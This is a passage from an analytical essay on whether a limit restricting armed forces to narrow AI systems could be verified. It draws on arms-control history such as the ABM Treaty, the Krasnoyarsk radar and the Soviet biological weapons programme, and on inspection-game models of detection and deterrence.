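Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, although it had nothing to hide, because Saddam Hussein's government expected the United States to use the information to overthrow it. Between the world wars, Britain resisted general arms inspections that would have revealed its weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons they could monitor from outside, and accepted inspections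 in the few cases where they thought they would expose little.

Even testing an AI model can expose a weakness to the inspector. Harack and colleagues imagine a state that inspects a rival's model using its own secret test images, including a particular camouflage pattern. If the model fails to recognise the pattern, the inspecting state learns that it can use the pattern to hide its tanks.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that two characteristics determine whether a technology suffers badly from this trade-off. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how developers make it, how armed forces deploy it, and how fast someone could convert a civilian version. Integration is how widely the technology is used within the armed forces and the civilian economy. Inspectors need more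 access when distinguishability is low, and they learn more secrets unrelated to the treaty when integration is high. Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 military technologies on both characteristics and compared the results with the history of attempts to control them.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: agreements, at first without inspections | Warships and combat aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
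| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite weapons, cyber weapons and drones: no agreements |

Governments find inspections harder to accept when a technology is integrated into many military and civilian systems. The same plant can enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside, but governments tolerate this because an enrichment plant reveals little about the rest of their forces. Space technology was harder to restrict. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and by the 1980s satellites supported many activities, from precision strikes to commercial shipping. The superpowers tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections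 could create an unacceptable risk.

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the same corner of the table, which they call the dead zone. Military and civilian AI look alike from outside, and any sign of their purpose is deep in the software. AI is also expected to be built into many other weapons and products, so states will fear that even limited access to one system could reveal something about the rest.

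They ask whether outsiders can tell military technology from civilian, but a narrowness limit adds a difficulty that their scheme does not cover. Inspectors would also have to tell narrow military systems from general-purpose ones, since a system could break the rule only if it was both military and general-purpose.

Limits on a technology can become easier to verify, though. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had grown larger, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. States could similarly separate military AI from civilian AI by using dedicated data centres. Narrowness might also reduce integration, since inspecting a recogniser that only finds mines should reveal little about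 the air force. That advantage would shrink if inspectors also had to trace all the recogniser's network connections to make sure it never consulted a general-purpose model.

The main hope of escaping the trade-off is privacy-preserving verification, in which computers that both sides trust run the checks and report only whether the inspected state complied. If inspectors learned nothing else, the trade-off would largely disappear. Harack and colleagues regard the practicality of such methods as the central technical question in their field. Their design needs a neutral data centre that both sides can monitor continuously, and they are not sure that anyone can build one. Someone would also have to check the inspecting state's secret tests for tricks like the camouflage pattern, and that check would itself need to be verified. For now, privacy-preserving verification is a research programme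 that might one day undermine the argument's premise.

### How fast a state could start using a forbidden model

In nuclear arms control, breakout time, the time a state would need to build a bomb, determines how often inspectors need to visit. A state that needs a year can safely go longer between inspections than one that needs a month. Loading a general-purpose model takes seconds or minutes, and a country with a large AI industry already has many working models of this kind. Only continuous monitoring, not periodic visits, could detect a change that fast.

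The inequality above shows why speed matters. In an invented example with no discounting, the deal is worth 5, the weapon is worth 20 and arming costs 0.5. If one period of cheating has a 10 percent chance of producing the weapon, a detection probability of about 22 percent is enough to make cheating unattractive. If the chance of success rises to 50 percent, even certain detection is not enough, because the state will too often have the weapon before its rival can react. Coe and Vaynman assume periods short enough to keep that chance small, which is harder to justify for a model that loads in seconds.

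However, an army that loads a prohibited model does not benefit right away, because the model is not connected to the army's sensors or supply records and officers have not learned when to trust it. Putting a model into service can take months, as the Pentagon's slow approvals show.

Peacetime delays probably overstate how long a determined state would need to break out. Much of the time goes on security reviews that a government at war could skip, and officers could practise beforehand with civilian chatbots. Breakout time also depends on the use. An officer can get a chatbot's help with a supply plan within minutes. Breakout may never be possible on a drone whose chip is too small to run a general-purpose model, which is one argument for capping the hardware on devices. Connecting a model to a targeting network falls between these. The premise that breakout is quick is therefore soundest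 for planning and staff work, and weakest for the weapons people usually have in mind when they discuss arms control.

### Whether an agreement can rest on a rule that states cannot check

So far the argument shows at most that verification would be weak. Concluding that states should choose another restriction also requires assuming that a weakly verifiable rule should not be the main part of an agreement.

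The history of the Chemical Weapons Convention supports that view. States agreed to it only after negotiators had spent decades solving the problem of verification. Harack and colleagues expect governments to be at least as demanding about AI if they think it could decide a war. Fujimoto and Benz warn that arms control without credible verification may bring limited security benefits.

Weak verification can also favour the less scrupulous side. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank, complains that the US government is typically reluctant to call out violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If so, a rule whose violations are hard to prove would make matters worse, because officials who wanted to avoid a confrontation could always say the case was unproven. A narrowness limit might also constrain the United States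 more than China, because the United States is more open.

Yet states have often accepted rules without inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention and the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions have no formal inspections. Lamberth and Scharre add the ban on blinding lasers, which has held so far although it restricts lasers by what they are designed to do rather than by their power. Vaynman finds in a 2026 book that rivals who have relied on informal understandings sometimes make lightly monitored agreements as a hedge when political change creates uncertainty. Defenders of a narrowness limit can also argue that a modest chance of being caught is enough to deter a state with much to lose.

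These precedents are less encouraging than they look. The great powers accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without verification partly because they doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Lamberth and Scharre themselves conclude that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable, but the United States currently treats general-purpose AI as very valuable.

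Narrowness limits are also hard to enforce through reciprocity. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that states mostly kept the laws of war when their enemies did. Such restraint depends on each side seeing what the other does. People can tell when they have been attacked with poison gas or bombs, but they cannot see that a language model chose the targets.

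The premise is convincing for the central limit in an agreement between rivals who both think the technology could decide a war. But it gives no reason to leave out a narrowness limit altogether, since states could adopt one as a declared policy alongside limits they can check.

### Which premises carry the argument

Harack and colleagues rated how well states could verify several kinds of AI agreement, immediately and after five years of serious preparation.

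| Type of rule | Verifiable if states began in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The ratings are expert judgments that no one has tested in a trial. They deliberately rest on pessimistic assumptions, for example that armed forces will use AI for highly secret work and that treaties may have to cover it. They also apply to rules on AI-enabled weapons in general, so they do not show how verifiable narrowness alone would be. A recogniser on a read-only chip would probably be easier to verify than the rating suggests, and a drone with an updatable language model might be harder.

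The higher rating for data centres does not fully apply to a narrowness limit either. A shipping company could lawfully ask a general-purpose model for a delivery schedule, but the same request from an army's supply officer would break the rule, so inspectors would need to know who sent it. Harack and colleagues say that rules on how people use models are generally harder to verify than rules on how developers build them, partly because the same computation can be allowed or forbidden depending on the context. Their study does not cover how to verify users' identities. The rating is more useful for data centres that belong to the armed forces, where inspectors could check every loaded model against an approved list.

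The difficulty of proving that a system lacks a capability matters less than its place at the head of the argument suggests, because inspectors can often check the system's size, outputs and training records instead. The software update problem is serious. It has several possible engineering solutions, but the main obstacle to them is that states won't let rivals handle their weapons. The most important factual premise is therefore that inspection would expose military secrets. If privacy-preserving checks worked on weapons, much of the rest of the argument would become a question of cost. Until they do, the outcome depends on how much uncertainty a government can tolerate, which varies with how much harm it thinks a violation would do.

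Most of these problems would arise under any rule about what a weapon's software may do. Operators could still change the software after an inspection, and inspectors could still learn too much. Critics who want a more verifiable restriction will not get one by replacing a narrowness limit with another rule about what the software may do.

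## The argument that imperfect verification still deters

Defenders of a narrowness limit can concede that inspectors would miss many violations and still think the rule worth having. Most train passengers buy tickets even though inspectors check few of them, because the fine is much larger than the fare. The argument assumes that a government breaks a rule only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. It also assumes that several weak sources of evidence can together make discovery likely enough and that other states would punish the offender, which are both harder to defend.

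### How likely detection has to be

Game theorists study this problem with inspection games. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines these as models in which an inspector checks whether another party is keeping an obligation it may want to break. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) traces the field to a 1962 model by the mathematician Melvin Dresher, who suggested using it to verify a nuclear test ban.

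In the simplest version, a state gains g if it cheats and nobody notices, and loses L if somebody does. Complying is worth zero. If p is the detection probability, cheating is worth (1 − p)g − pL on average. This is negative, so that cheating does not pay, when

p > g/(g + L)

Only the ratio of g to L matters, so the units are arbitrary. Suppose L is 40. If cheating would gain the state 10, the threshold is 10/50, and any detection probability above 0.2 is enough to deter it. If cheating would gain it 100, the threshold is 100/140, or about 0.71.

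This version assumes that discovery cancels the gain, which it often would not. An army that has secretly used a general-purpose model for two years can delete the model when a rival finds out, but it keeps the war plans and the officers who learned to work that way. If the cheater keeps everything, cheating is worth g − pL, and deterrence requires p to exceed g/L. Deterring the smaller gain then takes a detection probability above 0.25, while deterring the larger one would take a probability above 2.5, which is impossible.

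| Gain from cheating (loss if caught: 40) | Detection needed if the cheater forfeits the gain | Detection needed if the cheater keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Above 0.20 | Above 0.25 |
| 100 | Above 0.71 | No probability is high enough |

Most real cases fall between the two columns. Deterrence is possible only if the loss is greater than the part of the gain the cheater keeps. With a gain of 100 and a loss of 40, a cheater that keeps more than 40 percent of the gain will cheat even if certain to be caught. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models a related case, in which a thief steals nuclear material in stages and keeps what was taken earlier even if an inspector catches a later theft. The last theft may be worth the most because it completes a bomb.

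In Dresher's own game, an inspector has fewer visits than there are periods to cover, and the other side can count the visits. With two periods and one visit, an inspector who always came in the same period would leave the other one free. If a violator gains one unit when undetected and loses one when detected, the inspector does best to visit in the first period with probability one third. A party that violates at once then gains a third of a unit on average, and so does a party that waits and violates only if the visit has been used up. The other side can still expect to gain from cheating in this example, but it cannot raise that average by changing when it cheats.

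If an inspector and the inspected party choose at the same time, full compliance is unstable, because an inspector who expected it would have no reason to inspect. In 1966, Michael Maschler proposed a model in which the inspector commits publicly to a random schedule before the other side decides. Von Stengel shows that the inspected party then complies as long as inspections remain, although it may violate once they run out.

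A state that relies on intelligence instead of visits has no fixed number of inspections to use up, so its rival can't count how many remain. But the state also can't announce its methods, so deterrence depends on the rival's guess about how likely detection is.

Nobody knows g and L precisely. Avenhaus and Krieger find that in many of these games the best inspection schedule does not depend on them. But whether that schedule deters a state depends on g and L, which differ between states. When officials at the International Atomic Energy Agency wanted to apply one detection probability to states with different incentives, the statistician Carl Bennett objected that they were seeking "a technical solution of a political problem".

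### How weak checks add up

A check that is unlikely to find a violation in any one year may still find it eventually. If a violation has a 10 percent chance of discovery each year, the chance that it stays hidden for ten years is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35 percent, so the chance of discovery is about 65 percent. Using several sources also raises the chance of discovery within a single year. If three independent sources each have a 20 percent chance of finding the violation, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or about 49 percent. That is well above the table's threshold for the smaller gain but well below its threshold for the larger one.

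A violator can profit for years before it is caught, though. In some of Avenhaus and Krieger's models, it gains a fixed amount for each month or quarter that it goes undetected and pays a penalty when it is discovered. A potential violator therefore complies only if the penalty exceeds what it expects to gain before discovery. If the yearly chance of detection is 10 percent, detection takes ten years on average, so the penalty would have to be worth more than ten years of gains.

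Faster detection greatly reduces the penalty needed to deter cheating. One of their examples resembles a store of spent nuclear fuel, where a year-end inventory is certain to reveal any theft and inspectors can make one extra visit at the end of any of the first three quarters. If inspectors choose the best random timing for that visit, a thief can expect about five and a half months before discovery, and a penalty worth two quarters' gain is enough to deter the theft.

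The calculations above also assume that each failure to detect is independent of the others. On that assumption, the three sources would expose 99.9 percent of violations over ten years, a figure no intelligence service would believe. Real sources tend to fail together, because a single decision to classify a programme closes the budget records, silences the contractors and reduces the number of people who could defect. Sources also succeed together, because a defector can tell analysts which satellite images to re-examine.

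Suppose that half of all violators hide well and face a 2 percent chance of discovery each year, while the rest hide badly and face an 18 percent chance. The average is still 10 percent, but over ten years about 52 percent of violators would be caught instead of 65 percent. That includes 86 percent of those who hide badly and only 18 percent of those who hide well. Even 52 percent overstates the deterrent, because a government that plans to cheat can choose to hide well and expect a risk closer to 18 percent.

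### The cost of false alarms

More sensitive checks catch more violations but also lead to more false accusations. Suppose that inspectors test 1,000 military AI systems, of which 5 percent break the rule, and that their test catches 60 percent of violations and wrongly flags 10 percent of permitted systems. The test would flag 30 of the 50 forbidden systems and 95 of the 950 permitted ones, so only 24 percent of the flagged systems would actually break the rule.

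If inspectors add a second, independent test of the same quality and raise an alarm only when both tests are positive, about 65 percent of alarms are correct, but the share of violations caught falls from 60 to 36 percent. If they raise an alarm when either test is positive, they catch 84 percent of violations, but only about 19 percent of alarms are correct. Adding sources of evidence can therefore make detection more likely or alarms more believable, but a simple rule for combining them does not do both.

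Successful deterrence makes this problem worse. If only 1 percent of systems break the rule, the original test produces 6 correct alarms and 99 false ones. Compliance that high is plausible, since inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases, as Avenhaus and Canty point out in *Inspector Leadership* (1996).

False alarms also weaken the incentive to comply, because a state that may be punished anyway has less reason to behave. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, include this in their deterrence condition. If α is the chance of a false alarm and f is what one costs a compliant state, the condition becomes

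p > (g + fα)/(g + L)

With a gain of 10, a loss of 40, a 10 percent false-alarm rate and a harm of 20 from each false accusation, the threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.24. The increase is small here, but it grows with the harm from a false accusation, which could be large between nuclear-armed rivals.

### What could expose a breach without inspectors

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, notes that countries sometimes verify an agreement using only their own intelligence, which avoids most of the trade-off between transparency and security. Five intelligence sources look most useful for verifying a narrowness limit.

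| Source | What it could show | How a government could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement records | Contracts for general-purpose models, or for servers large enough to run them | Classify the budget, or buy through a civilian ministry |
| Contractors' statements | What a company tells investors and recruits about its military work | Impose secrecy clauses, or use state-owned suppliers |
| Defectors | Which models officers use and what they use them for | Keep knowledge within a small group |
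| Captured wreckage | How much computing hardware a weapon carries, and perhaps its model files | Encrypt the files |
| Network links | Heavy traffic between a headquarters and a data centre | Put the servers inside the headquarters |

The first two sources would probably expose a large American breach quickly, but they could yield very little against a more secretive government. Wreckage is useful against any country, but it is available only after someone has used the weapon.

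Most of this evidence would also be ambiguous. A large order of advanced chips could be for a forbidden language model or for training a permitted swarm controller. Network traffic can show that a headquarters is exchanging a lot of data with a data centre, but encrypted traffic doesn't show what software is running there. A defector whom others believed could settle the question.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

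The Biological Weapons Convention is the best-known test of a ban without inspections. Britain's draft provided for on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed that provision when they negotiated the final text, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, from CISSM at the University of Maryland. At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme. The programme became illegal when the treaty came into force in March 1975.

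The Soviet biological weapons programme was also very large. It included five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants working under civilian cover, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes it as by far the largest any nation has undertaken. A violation can therefore involve thousands of people and still stay mostly hidden.

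The strongest early clue was an accident in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk after maintenance staff failed to replace a filter. At least 68 people died. The National Security Archive, which has published many of the American intelligence files, reports that in October a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt printed a short report of a germ accident, and that American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring. They found roadblocks, decontamination trucks and a visit by the Soviet defence minister. The analysts knew where to look because of the newspaper report, so these sources were not independent of it.

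The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat and kept investigators out. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to review the evidence, doubted the American account and told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet one. Other scientists pointed out that a leak might have come from defensive research, which the treaty allowed. The United States had also accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. That charge, which investigators later found unsubstantiated, made the American account of the leak harder to believe, even though the account was true.

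The case became much stronger when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected in 1989. According to his obituary in The Guardian (2001), Western officials knew little about him and at first treated his information with caution, but the information allowed the British prime minister, John Major, to confront Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, 17 years after the treaty came into force. Meselson then led a team to Sverdlovsk and showed that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Yet Zilinskas (2016) reports in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that Russian officials later resumed denying that the programme had been offensive, and that its military records are still classified.

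The outside world did detect this violation, so a low chance of detection is only part of the explanation. Discovery was slow and disputed, and Moscow faced few consequences. Despite American accusations throughout the 1980s, the Soviet Union moved anthrax production to a new plant in Kazakhstan and developed a more lethal strain there.

The Soviet government also had a motive that the simple inspection game leaves out. According to historians quoted in the Bangor Daily News article *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Soviet officials seem to have expanded anthrax production partly because they wrongly believed that the United States was still making such weapons. Inspections could have shown them that it was not. Verification therefore has to reassure governments as well as deter them, and weak checks are worse at reassuring than at deterring. A 30 percent chance of catching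 a cheat may be enough to deter one, but a government that finds no violations with such checks learns little about whether its rival is cheating.

A single failure does not refute the deterrence argument. States that considered cheating and decided against it leave few traces, so the historical record makes deterrence look worse than it is. The Soviet case also involved a ban with no inspections, so it does not show whether weak inspections deter. CNAS counts the biological weapons ban among the most successful arms-control agreements despite its violators, because partial restraint still reduces harm.

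### Three inspections or seven

Governments negotiating a ban on nuclear tests disagreed about how much detection was enough. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article on lessons for AI agreements, stresses that neither came from a technical expert. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

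The deterrence condition shows why seismology could not settle how many inspections were enough. Suppose that instruments record 20 suspicious tremors a year, that one of them is a secret test, and that an inspection of the right site always finds it. Three random inspections then have a 15 percent chance of catching the test, and seven have a 35 percent chance. Three are enough to deter it if discovery would hurt Moscow about six times as much as the test would help, and seven are enough if discovery would hurt about twice as much. To choose between three and seven, American officials would have had to know how much Soviet leaders valued a test and how much they feared exposure.

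Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which argues that technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable answers but that "adequate" verification is a political decision. Instruments have detection limits and measurable false-alarm rates, but someone still has to decide how much risk is tolerable, and people who oppose a treaty for other reasons can exploit the uncertainty. In the debate over a nuclear test ban, for example, neither side based its standard on the science alone. A country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed that this would be easy, while supporters emphasised how difficult it would be and what would happen if the evasion failed.

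The same point weakens the critics' case against a narrowness limit. "Unverifiable" often means only that verification would fall short of a standard the speaker has chosen, so critics should say what detection probability they require and why. Defenders have to do the same, because some imperfect checks do not deter.

### What happens after detection

Fred Iklé, a RAND Corporation analyst who later ran the US arms-control agency, thought the debate about detection neglected what happens after a violation is found. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of discovery deters a state only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. His January 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", made the same point.

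Roberts (2001) reviews Iklé's answers in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. Iklé had little faith in world opinion, because people forget quickly. He thought economic and political sanctions would affect cautious governments more than adventurous ones, and that the injured state might drop the sanctions to protect some other policy. He expected neither world opinion nor sanctions to work without a military response.

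Iklé distinguished two military responses to a violation. The injured state can restore the balance, for instance by resuming whatever the treaty had banned. The violator is then no worse off than if there had been no agreement, and it may gain if it isn't caught. Iklé summed up the violator's reasoning as "heads you lose, tails we're even". If the injured state only restores the balance, L is zero in the deterrence condition, so detection has to be certain (g/g = 1). To deter violations, the injured state must also punish the violator, for example with a larger military build-up than it would otherwise have chosen. This is expensive and risks an arms race, so a violator has reason to doubt that its victim will do it.

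Roberts, writing after the Cold War, found that governments had built many institutions for dealing with violations, and that sanctions had sometimes helped. The American negotiator Robert Gallucci said they had contributed to North Korea's nuclear concessions in the 1990s. But allies had come to distrust American evidence, partly because of the yellow rain allegations. Treaties with many members had another weakness, because a violation in one region might not threaten members elsewhere. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's cheating, as did East Asian states in Iraq's. When the Soviet biological programme came to light, Britain and the United States set up a joint process with Russia to bring it into compliance. This was sensible diplomacy, but it did little to punish the violation.

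Restoration would be unusually easy under a narrowness limit. A state that caught its rival using general-purpose models could start using its own, and it would probably have good civilian ones available. This makes the response a weak deterrent, for Iklé's reason, but it also reduces the gain from cheating, because the violator's lead lasts only until its rival catches up. A lead of a few weeks may not be worth much, but a violator that has spent years putting its models into service could stay ahead for much longer.

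### What treaties have actually provided for

Two analyses from a research workshop at Uppsala University in April 2026 try to measure how much verification states have agreed to. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores 31 arms-control agreements from 0 to 100. The score gives the most weight to the number of verification mechanisms and how much access inspectors get. It also includes whether inspectors are independent, whether inspections happen automatically, what the treaty says about national technical means, and how many stages of a weapon's life the treaty covers.

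| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I (American and Soviet strategic nuclear weapons) | 58.69 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 53.74 |
| 2015 nuclear deal with Iran | 48.82 |
| Open Skies (observation flights) | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than the rest, though there were large exceptions, such as biological weapons. The researchers attribute the exceptions to politics. The strictest agreements were mostly between Washington and Moscow, which had similar power to demand access from each other. For AI, the researchers expect reporting duties and agreed triggers for further checks to be more feasible than deep access to models and training data.

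The researchers chose the weights themselves, and the score measures what a treaty provides for, not whether states obeyed it. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty scores near the top, although it ended in an accusation of cheating. The scores therefore can't show how much verification is enough to deter cheating, only that rivals have accepted widely varying amounts, including very little.

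In the other Uppsala analysis, *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) looked at 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight of any kind. They found 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. They warn that military AI could go the way of biological weapons, where states signed a treaty but reporting stayed voluntary and nobody checked compliance. Defenders of a narrowness limit can cite the 40 percent as evidence that governments often find unverified rules worth signing, but it doesn't show that those rules changed what governments did.

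### When the argument works for a narrowness limit

Weak verification can deter a violation if the violator would gain little compared with what it would lose if caught, if discovery would come before it secured most of the gain, if the evidence would convince the states that have to respond, and if those states are willing to do more than restore the balance. The violator also has to believe all this in advance. How well a narrowness limit meets these conditions depends on the kind of breach a government is considering.

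The argument works best for a large breach in peacetime by a fairly open country. An army that runs its targeting and planning on general-purpose models, as the United States now does with Maven, needs suppliers, data-centre capacity and thousands of trained users. Wider use of the models brings a larger gain but also means more people could reveal the breach, so the probability of detection tends to rise with the gain. This helps the defenders, though the simple formula does not capture it.

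The Soviet case weakens this argument, since secrecy protected a programme of some 50 institutes for years. A language model in a closed network is also less likely than an anthrax plant to be exposed by accident. Under the same narrowness limit, an open country that cheated could therefore be almost certain to be caught, while a closed one might run a risk of perhaps a few percent a year. Even if both intended to comply, the open country would have less reason to trust the arrangement.

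Small breaches are harder to deter, but they may matter less. If one unit puts a language model on its reconnaissance drones, a rival state might learn of it only from wreckage and would be unlikely to impose a heavy penalty. But the unit gains little, and an agreement could survive some such violations.

The deterrence argument mostly fails for a sudden breach at the start of a war. A government that is already fighting has little left to fear from sanctions, and the models could help it before anyone had proved that it was using them. According to CNAS, fear of reprisal restrains armies in wartime. But reprisal is a weak threat here, because an enemy that was also fighting for its survival would probably load general-purpose models anyway.

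The evidence would also have to persuade other governments, which depends partly on how the limit is worded. In the Sverdlovsk dispute, defensive research was a possible innocent explanation for an anthrax leak. An army accused of using a forbidden model could similarly claim that its software was a permitted planner with a conversational interface. A clear definition of a narrow system would make such excuses less credible and false accusations less common.

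The hardest condition to meet is still that the gain from cheating be small. If governments think that general-purpose models could decide a war, the lower row of the first table applies. Detection then has to be very likely, and it may not deter at all if the cheater keeps what it gained. More intelligence gathering cannot solve that problem, but a larger penalty might. If the loss from discovery rose from 40 to 160, the threshold for a gain of 100 would fall from 0.71 to about 0.38, and even a cheater that kept everything would be deterred by a 0.63 chance of discovery. Daley recommends that states agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and how they will respond, such as with more inspections or the loss of market access. A narrowness limit with agreed penalties would deter more than one with slightly better detection and no plan for responding to violations.

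## Replacing a hidden capability with something inspectors can observe

Negotiators can strengthen the deterrent effect of a weak check by agreeing on penalties, but they can also change what inspectors have to check. A proxy limit restricts something observable that stands in for a capability outsiders cannot see. Airport security uses one when it bans bottles larger than 100 millilitres. Screeners cannot easily tell a liquid explosive from shampoo, but they can read the size on the bottle. The rule also bans a lot of harmless liquids, and it would miss a dangerous one in a small bottle.

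Lamberth and Scharre suggest a similar approach for AI weapons. States that fear swarms of small armed drones could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they run, because a rule that allowed only "dumb" ones would be hard to verify. Inspectors can observe a drone's size, weight and payload, which take much longer to change than its software. Several Cold War treaties likewise limited whole classes of missile because checking which missiles carried nuclear warheads would have been harder. Every definition of narrowness allows swarm controllers, but a ban on small armed drones would cover many of them.

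### An air defence that might stop missiles

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 dealt with a problem much like narrowness. The United States and the Soviet Union each relied on being able to strike back after a nuclear attack, which a defence against ballistic missiles would threaten. Many officials expected each side to build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*. The treaty therefore allowed each country only two defended areas, later reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptors in each.

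Both countries also had anti-aircraft missiles, which engineers might improve until they could hit ballistic missiles. A state could then build a national missile defence and call it an air defence, much as an army might field a general-purpose model and call it a logistics planner. In the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, both sides promised not to give other weapons the capability to counter strategic ballistic missiles. That promise alone would have been about as hard to check as a narrowness limit, so negotiators backed it with rules on radar strength, testing and location, all of which a rival could monitor with its national technical means.

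A radar's ability to search the sky for small, distant objects depends on its average power multiplied by the area of its antenna. The *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) capped this product at three million, with power in watts and area in square metres. A radar with a 100-square-metre antenna could therefore average at most 30,000 watts. Satellites could photograph an antenna, and receivers could pick up its signals. The cap covered phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once. It made exceptions for the permitted missile defences, test ranges, early-warning radars and radars that tracked objects in space, and the exception for space tracking later caused trouble.

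The testing rule forbade either side to test an air defence "in an ABM mode". The American delegation said, for example, that an interceptor would break the rule if it flew against a target that followed the path of a strategic missile, or if it flew higher than it needed to hit aircraft. It said a radar would break the rule by measuring such a target as the target re-entered the atmosphere. The rule worked as a proxy for capability because a government is unlikely to rely on an untested defence to protect its cities, and because missile tests take place in the open sky, where the other side can observe them.

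These examples were only the American reading. The two governments did not agree on a definition until the *Agreed Statement* (1978) of the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that handled questions about compliance. Under that definition, a radar doing its normal job did not break the rule merely because a missile passed through its field of view. The two sides also promised not to test air defences and missile defences at the same range at the same time, so that neither would have to guess what the other was doing.

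The testing rule affected behaviour in at least one case. In 1973 and 1974, American sensors detected the Soviet Union using a radar for its SA-5 air-defence missile to track ballistic missiles in flight. The United States complained to the commission in 1975, and the tracking soon stopped. Critics were less satisfied with the commission's overall record. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, Richard Perle, an assistant defense secretary under Ronald Reagan, argued that the Carter administration had resolved its concerns by accepting what the Soviet Union had already done.

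The rule on location covered early-warning radars, which can detect incoming warheads from far away and so could also help to aim a missile defence. Banning them would have left both countries with less warning of an attack. The treaty instead required each new one to stand on the edge of the country and face outward, where it could give warning but would be of little use for defending the interior.

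Radar strength and location have rough equivalents for AI, such as the size and location of a data centre. The testing rule is harder to copy. A treaty could forbid armed forces from testing a model on battle planning, but engineers can run that test inside a closed building, with no flight for a rival to track.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a large phased-array radar under construction near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk. Cloud and long winter nights had delayed the discovery. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), a secret report by American photo analysts, compared the building with similar radars and estimated that work had begun two to two and a half years earlier. The site was about 760 kilometres from the nearest border, and the antenna faced across eastern Siberia.

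The analysts thought the radar was for early warning, in which case its location broke the treaty. They measured the slope of its antenna face at 20 degrees, the same as on other Soviet early-warning radars. The radars that managed Moscow's missile defence sloped at 25 degrees, and the one being built to guide its interceptors sloped at 30.

American officials disagreed about how dangerous the radar was. The Pentagon stressed that large radars take longer to build than other parts of a missile defence, so this one might be an early step towards a national system. Some intelligence analysts doubted that it was suited to such a system. Robert Gates of the CIA told Congress that such radars were fixed, open to direct attack and possibly vulnerable to the effects of nuclear explosions (Gordon, 1986, *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*).

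The Soviet government replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. But in an internal note, Katayev (1986), a member of the Communist Party's Central Committee staff, conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inward.

The radar was actually meant to close a north-eastern gap in an early-warning network that the Soviet government had approved in 1979, as Podvig (2002) recounts in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*. Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*, describes a CIA report of June 1986 that correctly identified this purpose and said the illegal site was chosen for its good transport links and lower cost. Podvig doubts that the gap was a serious risk, because the only American missiles that could have used it were poorly suited to a disarming first strike.

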